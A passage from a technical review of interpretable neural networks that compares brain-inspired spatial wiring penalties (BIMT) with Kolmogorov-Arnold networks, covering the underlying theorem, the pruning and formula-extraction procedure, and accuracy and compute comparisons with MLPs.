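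Distance only partly explained which connections were strong. In the example that Sheeran and colleagues plot, length accounted for about 18% of the variation in strength halfway through training (a correlation of −0.43) and 8% at the end (−0.28). *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) describes a similar sequence in spatial RNNs that model whole brain regions. The networks first came to reflect the brain's geometry, then partly lost that structure as they learned the task.

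Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, tested parts of the Cambridge design separately. They replaced the artificial grid with the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and in some versions also set the starting weights from those neurons' activity. They ran each version 20 times on three tasks, the first of which is the maze task.

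| Version | Maze | Noisy directions | Respond or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Grid distance | 62.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Grid distance, communication | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Real positions, communication | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Real positions, communication, starting weights from the mouse | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| The same, with those starting weights shuffled | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |

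A penalty on grid distance did not improve accuracy, with or without the communication term. The starting weights helped most consistently, but they helped just as much when Shakiba and colleagues assigned them to the wrong pairs of neurons, so the gain doesn't come from copying the mouse's circuit.

The baselines also look undertrained. An ordinary RNN should do better than chance at a task as easy as deciding whether to respond or hold back. On the maze task, Sheeran and colleagues got spatial and L1 networks above 90% with the same number of passes through the training data. The table therefore mostly shows which versions learn quickly under one set of training conditions.

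The most accurate version overall, which is not in the table, used a penalty that pushed the network to match the communication pattern of the mouse tissue. It was only weakly modular, while several less accurate versions had modularity scores of 0.4 to 0.5. A network can thus copy much from a brain and perform well without being strongly modular.

### Letting gradient descent move the neurons

Two 2025 projects let gradient descent choose the neurons' positions, and each gave distance a use to keep the neurons from all collapsing into one point.

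*Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the positions of neurons in feedforward networks and makes each weight equal to 1 divided by the distance between the two neurons it connects. Training also determines whether each neuron's output counts as positive or negative. With this method, a network with 2,048 hidden neurons needs 10,576 adjustable numbers instead of 1.6 million.

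The spatial network reached 92.2% accuracy on handwritten digits. An ordinary network of the same shape reached 97.5%, and one with only 14 hidden neurons and about as many parameters as the spatial network reached 94.3%. The spatial network's lower accuracy is probably due to its geometry. Input neurons that lie close together have nearly the same weight to every hidden neuron, so the network can't easily treat them differently.

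In principle, a reader could work out the size of every weight in such a network from the positions of the neurons in a drawing. But a weight would be zero only if the distance between two neurons were infinite, so the drawing needs a line for every connection, 1.6 million in all. Removing 80% of the connections during training hardly lowered the accuracy, but more than 300,000 remained.

Mészáros and colleagues used distance differently, to set how long a signal takes to travel between neurons. Their RNNs had 128 hidden neurons and learned to recognize spoken digits. Learning the neurons' positions instead of separate delays replaced about 16,000 adjustable delays with 256 coordinates and gave similar accuracy.

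They then raised the penalty on the weights in steps, with 20 runs at each strength. Under a plain L1 penalty, modularity rose at first but peaked before the strongest setting, whether or not the neurons had positions. Under a penalty weighted by distance, modularity kept rising up to the strongest setting. Accuracy fell as the penalty grew, so the most modular networks were less accurate than those trained with weaker penalties.

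At the strongest setting, the effects of the two penalties differ more than the modularity scores suggest. Mészáros and colleagues could delete all the recurrent connections from the networks with a plain L1 penalty without losing accuracy, so the modularity score for those connections describes wiring the networks had stopped using. The distance-weighted penalty probably avoids this because it divides each connection's length by the average length. Connections shorter than average are therefore penalized less than under plain L1, which lets the network keep its local loops.

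A neuron's position also came to reflect its function. Mészáros and colleagues could predict a hidden neuron's position from its input weights, and inputs for similar sound frequencies connected to neurons near each other. Deleting the longest connections hurt these networks less than it hurt networks with freely chosen delays, even when training included no penalty. But it remained unclear what each group of neighbouring neurons does, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the task.

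### Resemblance and readability

Resembling a brain may make a network harder to read. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) reports recordings of 1,081 neurons in five brain regions of animals that switched between tasks. In every region, individual neurons represented several aspects of the task at once. The neurons in Achterberg and colleagues' networks did something similar, which is good for a model of the brain but bad for someone who wants to label each neuron with one job. The BIMT networks trained on formulas, with one neuron for each square, were much easier to read and in this respect less like a brain.

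*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs* found that only spatial RNNs predicted measured brain scans, and only when the model's regions had their true arrangement. Such scans average over enormous numbers of neurons, so a good match is evidence about large-scale organization but little evidence about whether anyone could follow the computation in a circuit. Sheeran and colleagues call their networks' connectivity "readily interpretable", but they mean that the penalty explains why the connections are where they are, which doesn't explain what the connections compute.

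A group of neurons with dense internal wiring does not necessarily have its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman built RNNs from two modules of 25 neurons, each of which saw a different handwritten digit. The task ideally required the modules to exchange only one bit of information, whether a digit was odd or even. Yet the modules specialized only weakly even at modularity scores above 0.4. By Béna and Goodman's formula, a score of 0.4 means that 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist, which was evidently enough for each module to take on much of the other's function. Strong specialization appeared only when the modules were almost separate.

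In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo disabled functional clusters in RNNs whose neurons have no positions. Disabling one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Disabling another, which was active when the network had to answer in the opposite direction, hardly affected tasks that call for the direction shown. These clusters have identifiable roles even though their neurons are not grouped in space. Liu and colleagues report no such test for the patches on their grid, so the patches show where similar neurons lie, but not yet that each patch has its own role.

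Liu and colleagues argue for patches anyway, mainly because patches should last. Functional clusters may only reflect correlations in the inputs, as Khona and colleagues showed with unconnected neurons, and could disappear when the inputs change. A group of neurons with strong internal connections would remain, and the network could use it on new tasks. This is plausible but untested, since all the tasks in their experiments were present from the start. A direct test would be to train a BIMT network on some of the tasks, add the rest later, and see whether it reuses the existing patches.

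## From modular training to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In April 2024, less than a year after Liu and Tegmark published BIMT, they and six colleagues introduced a different kind of readable network, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in *KAN* (2024). A KAN has a learned one-variable function on each connection, and its neurons only add their inputs. The neurons have no positions, so no connection is longer than another.

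KANs and BIMT share an aim and two authors, but Liu's account of how KANs originated only partly supports seeing them as the next version of BIMT.

### What Liu has said about the origin

On 8 July 2023, two months after the BIMT preprint, Liu published a blog post called *Symbolic Regression? Structure Regression!* Symbolic regression means searching for the exact formula behind some data. Liu proposed a more modest goal, structure regression, which means finding out how the variables combine without necessarily finding a formula. Discovering that y = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f3(x3) counts as a success even if nobody can name the three functions. He argued that few functions have names, and that a curve drawn at random on paper almost certainly doesn't. He offered BIMT as a method for structure regression, but thought it "very likely not the ultimate answer".

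The post's sum of one-variable functions is what a neuron in a KAN computes, but this resemblance is easy to see only in hindsight. Liu did not mention the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem in the post.

Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* gives the fullest account of what happened next. Liu and Tegmark had been trying to make networks understandable for scientific work, but "things weren't panning out". In January 2024, in what the magazine calls an act of desperation, Liu decided to try the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem. Tegmark expected a dead end, because he knew a 1989 paper that had dismissed the theorem as irrelevant to networks that learn. Liu spent about a week building two-layer prototypes, which did badly on the scientific tasks he had in mind. Tegmark then suggested using more than two layers, and the results began to look promising.

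Quanta Magazine doesn't name the earlier efforts, which may have included BIMT, the group's attempts to analyse ordinary networks, or both. In MIT Technology Review's *A new way to build neural networks could make AI more understandable*, Liu describes how hard it was to interpret MLPs even when they had learned from simple artificial data. "We wanted to change the architecture," he says. BIMT doesn't change the architecture, so the remark would make sense from someone who had found BIMT insufficient, but it would make just as much sense from someone who had never used it.

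The inspirations Liu names for KANs come from mathematics and physics. In AIVO's interview *AI + Science*, he says he wanted to build the symbolic structure of equations such as E = mc² into neural networks. The abstract of a later Simons Foundation talk, *Towards Unification of Artificial Intelligence and Science*, gives the Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem as the inspiration. Liu's doctoral thesis (2025) presents KANs and BIMT as separate examples of transparent AI built on scientific principles, with KANs inspired by mathematics and BIMT by neuroscience.

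Liu returned to his 2023 theme in a later post, *Achieving AGI Intelligently*. There he calls KANs "structuralist" and places them between symbolic models and MLPs, much as he had placed structure regression between formulas and purely empirical models. But he drew this connection after the fact, and he didn't mention BIMT.

*KAN* cites BIMT as an example of "active" interpretability research, in which people design networks or training methods to be readable, and puts KANs in the same category. A few months later, the follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* (2024) adopted BIMT's neuron swapping for KANs. There is no evidence that the idea of a wiring cost led to KANs.

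### The theorem and the old objection

In 1957, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed in separate papers that continuous functions of many variables can be built from continuous functions of one variable and addition. For a function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1,

f(x1, …, xn) = sum over q from 1 to 2n + 1 of Φq(φq,1(x1) + … + φq,n(xn))

With two inputs, there are five terms. In each term, one inner function φ acts on x1 and another on x2, and an outer function Φ acts on the sum of their outputs. That makes ten inner functions and five outer ones.

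Multiplication is a simple example, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The product xy needs only two of the five terms. The inner functions add up to x + y in one term and x − y in the other, and the outer functions square these sums and divide the results by 4 and −4, respectively.

The outer functions are essential because a plain sum g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … can't even multiply two numbers. Raising x from 0 to 1 changes xy by y, but it changes a plain sum by the same amount whatever y is. Scientific American's *An Alternative to Conventional Neural Networks* leaves out the outer functions when it describes the theorem as turning f into such a sum.

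The 1989 objection is that the theorem guarantees continuous inner functions but not smooth ones. They can even be fractal, with new detail at every scale. In Kolmogorov's construction, the inner functions don't depend on f. Roughly, they assign each small patch of the input region its own stretch of the number line, and the outer functions supply the value of f for that patch. Because the patches have to become ever smaller, the inner functions become extremely jagged. Gradient descent would struggle to learn such functions, and a person could learn nothing about f by looking at them.

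In the slides for a conference talk on KANs, Liu, Wang and colleagues give three reasons for what they call "naive" optimism. An approximation is often good enough, so the functions don't have to match f exactly. Deeper networks can represent more with smooth functions than two layers can. And KANs may work in typical cases even if they fail in the worst ones. Their example for depth is

exp(sin(x1² + x2²) + sin(x3² + x4²))

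Three layers can compute this one step at a time, using only smooth functions. The first squares the inputs, the second applies the sines, and the third applies the exponential. A two-layer network would have to merge some of these steps, which may not be possible with smooth functions.

According to the slides, the objection was still partly right. Some functions may have no smooth representation of this kind, however many layers the network has, and training may not find one where it exists. The theorem therefore supports KANs less than their name suggests. It guarantees that a two-layer network exists, but that network may be impossible to learn, and the guarantee does not extend to the deep, smooth networks that people train in practice.

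### What a KAN layer does

A KAN layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m functions, one for each connection. Each output neuron adds up the values that arrive:

output j = φ1,j(x1) + φ2,j(x2) + … + φn,j(xn)

The theorem corresponds to two such layers, with 2n + 1 neurons between them. A KAN can have any number of layers of any width. Researchers write its shape as a list, so [2,5,1] means two inputs, five hidden neurons and one output.

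To make each function trainable, KANs represent it as a spline, a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The program divides the input range into G intervals and spreads fixed bump-shaped curves across them. It multiplies each bump by a number that gradient descent adjusts, then adds the results. With pieces of order k, usually 3, each function has G + k bumps. A cubic bump covers only four intervals, so training can bend the curve in one place without changing the rest. A spline covers only a limited range, so the program moves the intervals during training if a neuron's values drift outside them. Each connection also adds a multiple of SiLU, the fixed function that BIMT's networks use at their neurons.

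This flexibility takes many parameters. A KAN with L layers of N neurons has about N² × L connections, each with G + k parameters, for a total of O(N²LG). An MLP of the same shape needs only O(N²L). For three layers of 100 neurons with G = 5 and k = 3, the KAN needs 240,000 parameters and the MLP needs 30,000. *KAN* argues that a KAN can usually be much narrower. With ten neurons per layer, it would need only 2,400 parameters, but whether ten are enough depends on the task.

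Unlike an MLP, a KAN learns its nonlinear functions and places them on the connections. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also built a network with learned functions at the neurons and ordinary weights on the connections. This network needs far fewer parameters than a KAN, about N²L + NLG, but its drawings were much harder to understand on examples where KANs were perfectly readable. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which are hard to interpret and leave the learned functions too much freedom. They call these results preliminary. If the results hold up, making a network readable requires removing the weights as well as learning the functions.

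### Two penalties

A KAN trained only to fit the data would still use all its connections. As in BIMT, training therefore includes a penalty that favours sparsity. A function has no single weight to penalize, so *KAN* defines the function's size as the average absolute value of its output over the training examples. The L1 penalty is the sum of these sizes.

The researchers found that L1 alone did not make KANs sparse enough, so they added an entropy penalty. If p is a function's share of the total size in its layer, the layer's entropy is

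S = −(sum over all functions in the layer of p × log p)

The entropy is zero if one function accounts for everything and highest if all are equally large. The full training loss is

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (L1 penalty + entropy penalty)

where both penalties are sums over the layers, usually with equal weight.

A small calculation shows what the entropy adds. Suppose the network has to learn exp(sin(πx) + y²), with x and y between −1 and 1. One hidden neuron can add sin(πx) and y², and its outgoing connection can apply exp(t) to the sum. Two hidden neurons can produce the same output if each adds half of sin(πx) to half of y² and each outgoing connection applies exp(2t)/2.

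| | One hidden neuron | Two hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in use | 3 | 6 |
| L1 penalty | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.64 | 2.03 |

L1 doesn't distinguish between the two designs, just as it doesn't distinguish between one weight of 2 and two weights of 1 in an MLP. The entropy penalty favours the simpler design. This agrees with the experiments, in which networks trained on the same formula without the entropy penalty contained many duplicate functions.

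The L1 penalty can also fall without any change in the network's output. This happens if the functions leading into a hidden neuron shrink to a tenth of their size and the next function becomes ten times as sensitive. Entropy depends only on each function's share of the layer's total size, so shrinking a whole layer by the same factor doesn't lower it.

### From fifteen curves to a formula

*KAN* demonstrates the whole procedure on exp(sin(πx) + y²), starting with a [2,5,1] network, the shape that the theorem gives for two inputs. This network has 15 functions.

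1. **Training.** The network learns from examples under both penalties. The program then draws each function as a small curve on its connection and fades the curves with little output.
2. **Pruning.** For each hidden neuron, the program finds the largest incoming function and the largest outgoing one. It keeps the neuron only if both sizes exceed a threshold, normally 0.01. Here it removes four of the five hidden neurons, which leaves a [2,1,1] network with three curves.
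3. **Naming the curves.** One curve looks like a sine wave, one like a parabola and one like an exponential. The user assigns these functions, or asks the program which known functions fit best. The curves may be shifted or stretched, so the program fits each one as c × f(a × t + b) + d.
4. **Retraining.** Now only the constants a, b, c and d can change, 12 numbers in all. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the chosen functions are almost certainly right.
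5. **Reading off the formula.** The program prints 1.0 × exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

The fourth step is a better check than anything a BIMT drawing offers, because a wrong choice of functions would normally leave an error that further training can't remove. But real measurements contain noise, so even the right formula leaves some error, and a slightly wrong one can fit as well. The correct functions also have to be on the program's list. In one example in *KAN 2.0*, a network learned the kinetic energy of a fast-moving particle, 1/√(1 − v²) − 1, but the program couldn't name the curve because it searched only simple functions. The researchers split the curve into two steps and told the network that the first was a square.

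The first step is not fully reliable either. With some random starting weights, the pruned network was larger than necessary. With too few spline intervals, a single curve couldn't bend enough, so the network combined several to do the job of one, which made it harder to interpret. The result also depends on the penalty strength λ. BIMT has similar problems with starting weights and penalty strength, so changing the building block did not solve them.

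The size of a function also proved to be a misleading measure of importance, since a large function may lead to a neuron that has no effect on the output. In a KAN trained on (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)², all four inputs matter equally, but by size x3 and x4 looked more important than x1 and x2. This is probably because training can shrink the functions in one layer and make the next layer more sensitive to compensate. *KAN 2.0* therefore introduces a score calculated backwards from the output. Each connection receives a share of the score of the neuron it leads to, in proportion to how much its function varies compared with that neuron's total. Shrinking both by the same factor leaves the share unchanged, and the new score rated the four inputs equally.

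### Comparing the two designs

| | BIMT | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on each connection | A number | A one-variable function |
| At each neuron | Addition and a fixed nonlinear function | Addition |
| Positions of neurons | Affect the training penalty | Affect only the drawing |
| What makes the network simpler | L1 penalty weighted by length, and swaps | L1 and entropy penalties, then pruning |
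| What the drawing contains | Lines of different thickness | A curve on each connection |
| Best result for a reader | Visible modules | A formula |

BIMT trains a standard MLP with an added penalty on connection length. KANs replace the MLP's weights and fixed activation functions with learnable functions on the connections, but they are still trained to use few connections and meant to be inspected by eye.

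In a May 2024 blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Liu writes that KANs have more complicated "atoms" than MLPs but combine them in simpler ways. In BIMT's formula tasks, for example, one MLP needed three SiLU units to compute each square, and Liu and colleagues had to write out the weights to recognize the squares. A KAN can compute a square with a single parabola, which a reader recognizes at once.

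This advantage depends on the operation. The same post gives two ways for a KAN to compute Hooke's law, F = kx, which says that the force of a spring is its stiffness times its extension. One uses two hidden neurons and the identity kx = ((k + x)² − k² − x²)/2. The other uses one hidden neuron and the identity kx = exp(log k + log x), but works only for positive numbers. *KAN 2.0* reports that a KAN trained on xy learned a third way, the difference of squares given above as an example of the theorem. The paper says this was "far from obvious" from the drawing, even though the researchers knew that the network had learned to multiply.

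To fix this, they added neurons that multiply their inputs. On the same task, the new network used one multiplication neuron and only straight-line functions. This makes the drawing much easier to read, but it also shows that a KAN's readability depends heavily on whether its designers supplied the operations the task needs. A BIMT network has no such list of operations, and it can show that two parts of a problem are separate even if no one recognizes what either part computes.

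The first KAN paper had moved away from this kind of result. Tegmark told Quanta Magazine that an interpretable network should produce "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". *KAN 2.0* calls the earlier definition of interpretability "somewhat narrow" and points out that many systems in chemistry and biology are too complex for a formula. It adds two easier goals, finding the inputs that matter and finding the modular structure. The second is close to the structure regression Liu proposed in 2023, and *KAN 2.0* returns to BIMT for it.

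### Neuron swapping returns

KANs have the same permutation symmetry as MLPs, and the entropy penalty, like L1, does not depend on the order of the neurons. Even a sparse KAN can therefore look tangled when drawn.

*KAN 2.0* solves this with auto_swap, which it credits to *Seeing is Believing* and *Growing Brains*. This adopts only the swapping part of BIMT, since *KAN 2.0* describes no penalty on connection length during training. Other penalties make the network sparse, and the swaps tidy its diagram.

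The researchers tested auto_swap on KANs and MLPs using two tasks. In one, the parity task, the network receives ten bits and has five outputs. Each output depends on its own pair of bits and is 1 if exactly one bit in the pair is 1. Auto_swap revealed the modules in both networks, and the KAN's modules were simpler.

The KAN's modules are simpler because it can add the two bits, which gives 0, 1 or 2, and then apply one curve that is high at 1 and low at 0 and 2. This takes one hidden neuron per pair, while an MLP whose neurons turn negative numbers into zero needs at least two.

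In the majority-vote task, the network receives nine bits in three groups of three and has to find the majority in each group, then the majority of the three results. The KAN showed this structure even before auto_swap, which only made the drawing more orderly. The MLP's first layer of weights gave some indication of which bits belonged together, but the overall structure remained unclear with or without auto_swap.

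Swapping can't do more than this, because a neuron that receives signals from all three groups will do so wherever it is placed. The parity task is much easier in this respect, because the other eight bits carry no information about a given output. In the majority-vote task, mixing the groups is useful. A network that ignores the groups and only checks whether at least five of the nine bits are 1 gives the right answer for 458 of the 512 possible inputs, or 89%. Early in training, gradient descent may therefore produce neurons that count all nine bits, and there is little pressure to separate the groups again later.

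We can't infer from this result how BIMT would have done, because its length penalty might have removed some of the connections between groups. The natural comparison would have been an MLP trained with both the penalty and the swaps. The tests consist of individual drawings without modularity scores or repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that KANs are generally more modular than MLPs. They do show that swapping works on a network with functions instead of weights, and that it can't make a network modular if its connections are already mixed.

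### Finding structure without looking at the wiring

*KAN 2.0* also describes a way to find structure without examining the neurons. It calls this functional modularity, using the term to describe the function that the whole network computes, not groups of neurons.

Suppose f(x1, x2, x3, x4) = g(x1, x2) + h(x3, x4). Changing x1 may alter the effect of x2 but not of x3 or x4, so the second derivative of f with respect to x1 and x3 is zero everywhere. The program calculates these derivatives for every pair of inputs to check whether the inputs fall into separate groups. For products, it first takes the logarithm, which turns them into sums. Another test detects whether some inputs affect the output only through a single combined quantity, as x and y do in a function of x² + y². The program applies these tests first to pairs and then to larger groups, building a tree that shows how the inputs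 combine.

The researchers tested this on two formulas, (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)² and sin(x1)/√(x2² + x3²). With enough training, the trees were correct for both KANs and MLPs. Early in training on the second formula, both networks seemed to treat all three inputs as separate factors, and they grouped x2 and x3 correctly only as the error fell.

Users can then build the structure into a new network by naming the neurons that belong to a module, and the program removes the connections between that module and the rest. For the formula qvB/m, the researchers trained a large KAN, found from its tree that the four inputs were separate factors, and trained a second KAN with this structure to obtain the formula. The first network supplies evidence for the modules, whereas the designers in Jacobs and Jordan's experiments had to guess them beforehand.

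The tests can be unreliable because they use second derivatives, which can be wrong even when training has made the network's outputs almost right. Adding a ripple of ε × sin(x/ε) to a function, for example, changes its value by at most ε but its second derivative by up to 1/ε. *KAN 2.0* calls such extreme cases unlikely but warns that the trees can depend on the random start and on the thresholds a user chooses.

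Because the trees for MLPs are correct, readable wiring is less important to someone who wants to understand a set of data. The trees are less useful for understanding the network itself, because the tree for an MLP may correctly group x1 with x2 even if every hidden neuron mixes all four inputs. It therefore doesn't identify which neurons to examine, or which to change if the network makes a mistake.

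## How well Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have held up

Liu's team presented KANs as both more accurate and easier to read than MLPs. In the first abstract of *KAN*, they write that "much smaller KANs can achieve comparable or better accuracy than much larger MLPs". A later version drops both uses of "much" and limits the claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". In later comparisons at equal size and equal computation, the narrower claim has held up much better.

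### The fourth-power law

The claim about accuracy rests on a theorem. Suppose that some KAN, of any depth, computes a function exactly and uses only smooth one-variable functions. If we replace these with cubic splines on G intervals, the error is at most C/G⁴, where C is a constant. The number of parameters grows in proportion to G, so doubling the size of the network should cut the error to a sixteenth. An older estimate divides the exponent by the number of inputs, so with 100 inputs, doubling the size would reduce the error by less than 3%.

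A smooth decomposition may not exist, and even if it does, training may not find it. The constant C also depends on the function, so problems with many inputs can still be harder.

To test the law, Liu's team chose five functions with known smooth decompositions, including one with 100 inputs. The KANs came close to the predicted rate, while the MLPs improved slowly and soon plateaued. But on exp(sin(πx) + y²), the error of even an ideally shaped KAN fell only with the third power of G, so doubling G cut it to an eighth. A few test points with large errors caused the shortfall, and the median error fell at closer to the fourth power. Adding intervals also helps only while there are enough data to fit them. A larger KAN, with 15 functions and 1,000 training examples, got worse beyond about 50 intervals, roughly where it had as many parameters as examples.

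Results were mixed on functions that the team had not chosen for their structure. KANs did better than MLPs with the same number of parameters on 15 special functions, such as Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves. But on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, MLPs with only five neurons per layer did about as well as KANs on average. The researchers suspect that these formulas were too simple for KANs to have an advantage, because the formulas mostly vary smoothly, while special functions often oscillate.

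KANs had their largest lead on a Poisson equation, a differential equation that describes electric potentials, among other things. A KAN with about 100 parameters reached a squared error of 10⁻⁷, and an MLP with about 10,000 reached 10⁻⁵, so the KAN's typical error was ten times smaller. The exact solution was sin(πx) × sin(πy²), and the researchers acknowledge that such a formula may favour KANs. A later study of differential equations, *A comprehensive and FAIR comparison between MLP and KAN representations*, found that the original spline KANs "lack accuracy and efficiency".

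### Knots

The best-known demonstration in *KAN* concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. A team at Google DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict a knot's signature from 17 other invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. They worked out which inputs mattered most, and mathematicians used this to find a formula and prove a new theorem. Liu's team gave the same task to a KAN with a single hidden neuron.

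| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP | about 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN | about 200 | 81.6% |
| Small MLP | 60 | 80% |

A laboratory at Georgia Tech produced the small MLP soon after the preprint appeared, and Liu's team added it in a note to their table. The small MLP removes most of the KAN's apparent advantage over DeepMind's network, which was far larger than the problem required. Liu's team concluded that many scientific tasks may need less computation than people think, "either with MLPs or with KANs".

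The KAN was more helpful for finding which inputs matter. In its drawing, the signature depended most on the real part of a complex number called the meridional translation, whereas DeepMind's analysis had emphasized the imaginary part. Further tests supported the drawing, with 65.0% accuracy from the real part alone and 43.8% from the imaginary part alone.

The researchers then used KANs to search for a formula. Below, r and i are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, and l is the longitudinal translation, another invariant.

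| Origin | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians, guided by DeepMind's MLP | l × r / (r² + i²) | 83.1% |
| KAN, shape [3,1] | Mixture of sine, absolute value and exponential | 62.6% |
| KAN, shape [3,1,1] | Tangent of several exponentials | 71.9% |
| KAN, shape [3,2,1] | Sines, tangents and exponentials with more than 20 constants | 84.0% |
| The same shape, fitted to a ratio of polynomials | 4.76 × l × r / (6.05r² + 3.54i² + 3.09i) | 82.8% |
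| Two KANs, one divided by the other | Ratio that uses only l and r | 77.8% |

Only the longest formula beats the human one, by 0.9 percentage points, and a mathematician would learn little from reading it. Its values almost match those of the human formula (the squared correlation is 0.997), so the network had found the right quantity but in an unrecognizable form. The researchers got a formula that resembles the human one only after they assumed the answer was a ratio of two polynomials.

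The researchers also looked for relations among all 18 invariants without choosing one to predict. They trained 200 KANs to tell real knots from fake ones, which they made by shuffling each invariant's values among the knots. This turned up three relations: the signature's known dependence on other invariants, a product formula that is true by definition, and a well-known inequality. "We have not discovered anything new yet," they write. The experiment was still a fair test of the method, since the training didn't specify which relations to look for.

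### Trapped electrons

The example from physics is Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps electron waves. In some models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates the trapped states from those that extend through the material. Liu's team trained KANs on simulated data from three models whose mobility edges physicists already knew.

The KANs needed human choices each time. In the first model, the user fixed the last function and assumed that one input enters as a straight line. In the second, the user allowed only straight lines and parabolas. With E for the energy, s for the strength of the potential that traps the waves and a for a constant of the model, the exact boundary is

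aE + 2s − 2 = 0

and the KAN produced

1.52E² + 21.06aE + 0.66E + 3.55a² + 0.91a + 45.13s − 54.45 = 0

Divided by 22.6, the main terms become 0.93aE + 2.00s − 2.41. The constant is about 20% too large, and the extra terms probably offset part of the difference. The formula classified 99.0% of the states correctly, so a physicist could use it as a good hint but would still have to guess which terms to drop.

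The third model's boundary is more complicated and contains cosh(p). Automatic fitting gave a long formula with nested sines and arctangents. To simplify it, the user had to guess how the boundary depends on p. The accuracy was about 97% with cosh and 95.4% with a parabola, so someone who did not expect cosh could easily have settled for the parabola. These examples show that a KAN can help a physicist test guesses, but they are weak evidence that it can find an unknown law without such guesses.

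### Accuracy at equal size

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), from the National University of Singapore, compared Kolmogorov-Arnold networks with multilayer perceptrons across several fields. It matched the networks first by number of parameters and then by amount of arithmetic.

| Field | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine-learning tables | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
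| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Sound | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, no clear difference on the other |
| Mathematical functions, equal parameters | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Mathematical functions, equal arithmetic | 8 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

The mathematical functions were special functions from the KAN paper, where KANs had already done well, so this choice may have favored KANs. Network size may have worked against them, because the KANs for the first four fields had at most 16 neurons per hidden layer. The comparison is therefore good evidence about small networks but weak evidence about large ones.

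Yu and colleagues then replaced the fixed functions at the MLPs' neurons with splines. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight mathematical functions. The KANs' advantage in accuracy therefore comes from the splines. Putting the splines on the connections instead of at the neurons is meant to make the network readable, and doesn't seem to make it more accurate.

Results on forgetting follow a similar pattern. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one. Liu's team trained a KAN on a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time, and it retained all five because each bump in a spline affects only a short stretch of the curve. Yu and colleagues trained KANs on three groups of handwritten digits, one group at a time. After the last group, the KANs scored 0% on the first two, while an MLP with about 400,000 parameters still scored 74% and 65%. In *Catastrophic Forgetting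 in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that KANs retain simple tasks with few inputs but forget in image classification and language modelling. The difference probably arises because the peaks lie on different parts of one curve, whereas images of different digits use the same range of brightness for each pixel, so new training changes the same parts of the splines.

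More recent comparisons don't support the broad claim either. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but systematically more accurate than KANs. But the best MLP was much larger, so the comparison doesn't settle which design is better for small models. The evidence supports using KANs to fit mathematical functions with few parameters, but gives little reason to expect them to be more accurate than MLPs on images, sound or text.

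### What KANs cost

A KAN does much more arithmetic than an MLP of the same shape. By Yu and colleagues' formula, a connection with a cubic spline on five intervals takes 262 operations, compared with 2 in an MLP. They count 11 parameters for it, instead of 1, so a KAN does about 12 times as much arithmetic as an MLP with the same number of parameters. The ratio depends on the settings. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives 52.9 million operations for a KAN and 1.63 million for an MLP of almost the same size, a ratio of 32.

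Liu's team reported from the start that KANs usually train ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters. They explained that a KAN has a different function on every connection, while computers are fastest when they apply the same function to many numbers. They also wrote that they "did not try hard to optimize KANs' efficiency", and they considered the slowness an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

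Other researchers have made progress on this problem without solving it. *PowerMLP* (2024) describes a variant that does less than a tenth of the arithmetic of a KAN with the same number of parameters. But reducing the arithmetic does not always reduce the running time by as much. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) timed a KAN layer that uses polynomials instead of splines and does only about 0.7% more arithmetic than an MLP layer. The KAN layer was still 9.2 times slower than the MLP layer on an Apple chip and 5.5 times slower on an Nvidia graphics card. Nearly all the extra time went into evaluating the polynomials in many small steps. Automatic code optimization doubled the KAN layer's speed on the Apple chip but left it 4.6 times slower than the MLP layer. Alves and Vicente think that closing the gap would take specially written low-level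 code, which supports the view that this is an engineering problem.

KANs are also much slower than MLPs in ordinary use. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares the two on 12 classification datasets, using KANs with about 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The KANs took more than 30 seconds to train on every dataset, while the MLPs rarely took more than five. The KANs often took over 100 milliseconds to make predictions, compared with 3 for the MLPs.

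A KAN can still take less compute than an MLP if it can do the task with a much smaller network. In the aerodynamic study, the best KAN was so much smaller than the best MLP that it trained significantly faster. But the knot example shows why such comparisons should also include a smaller MLP.

### KAN layers in language models

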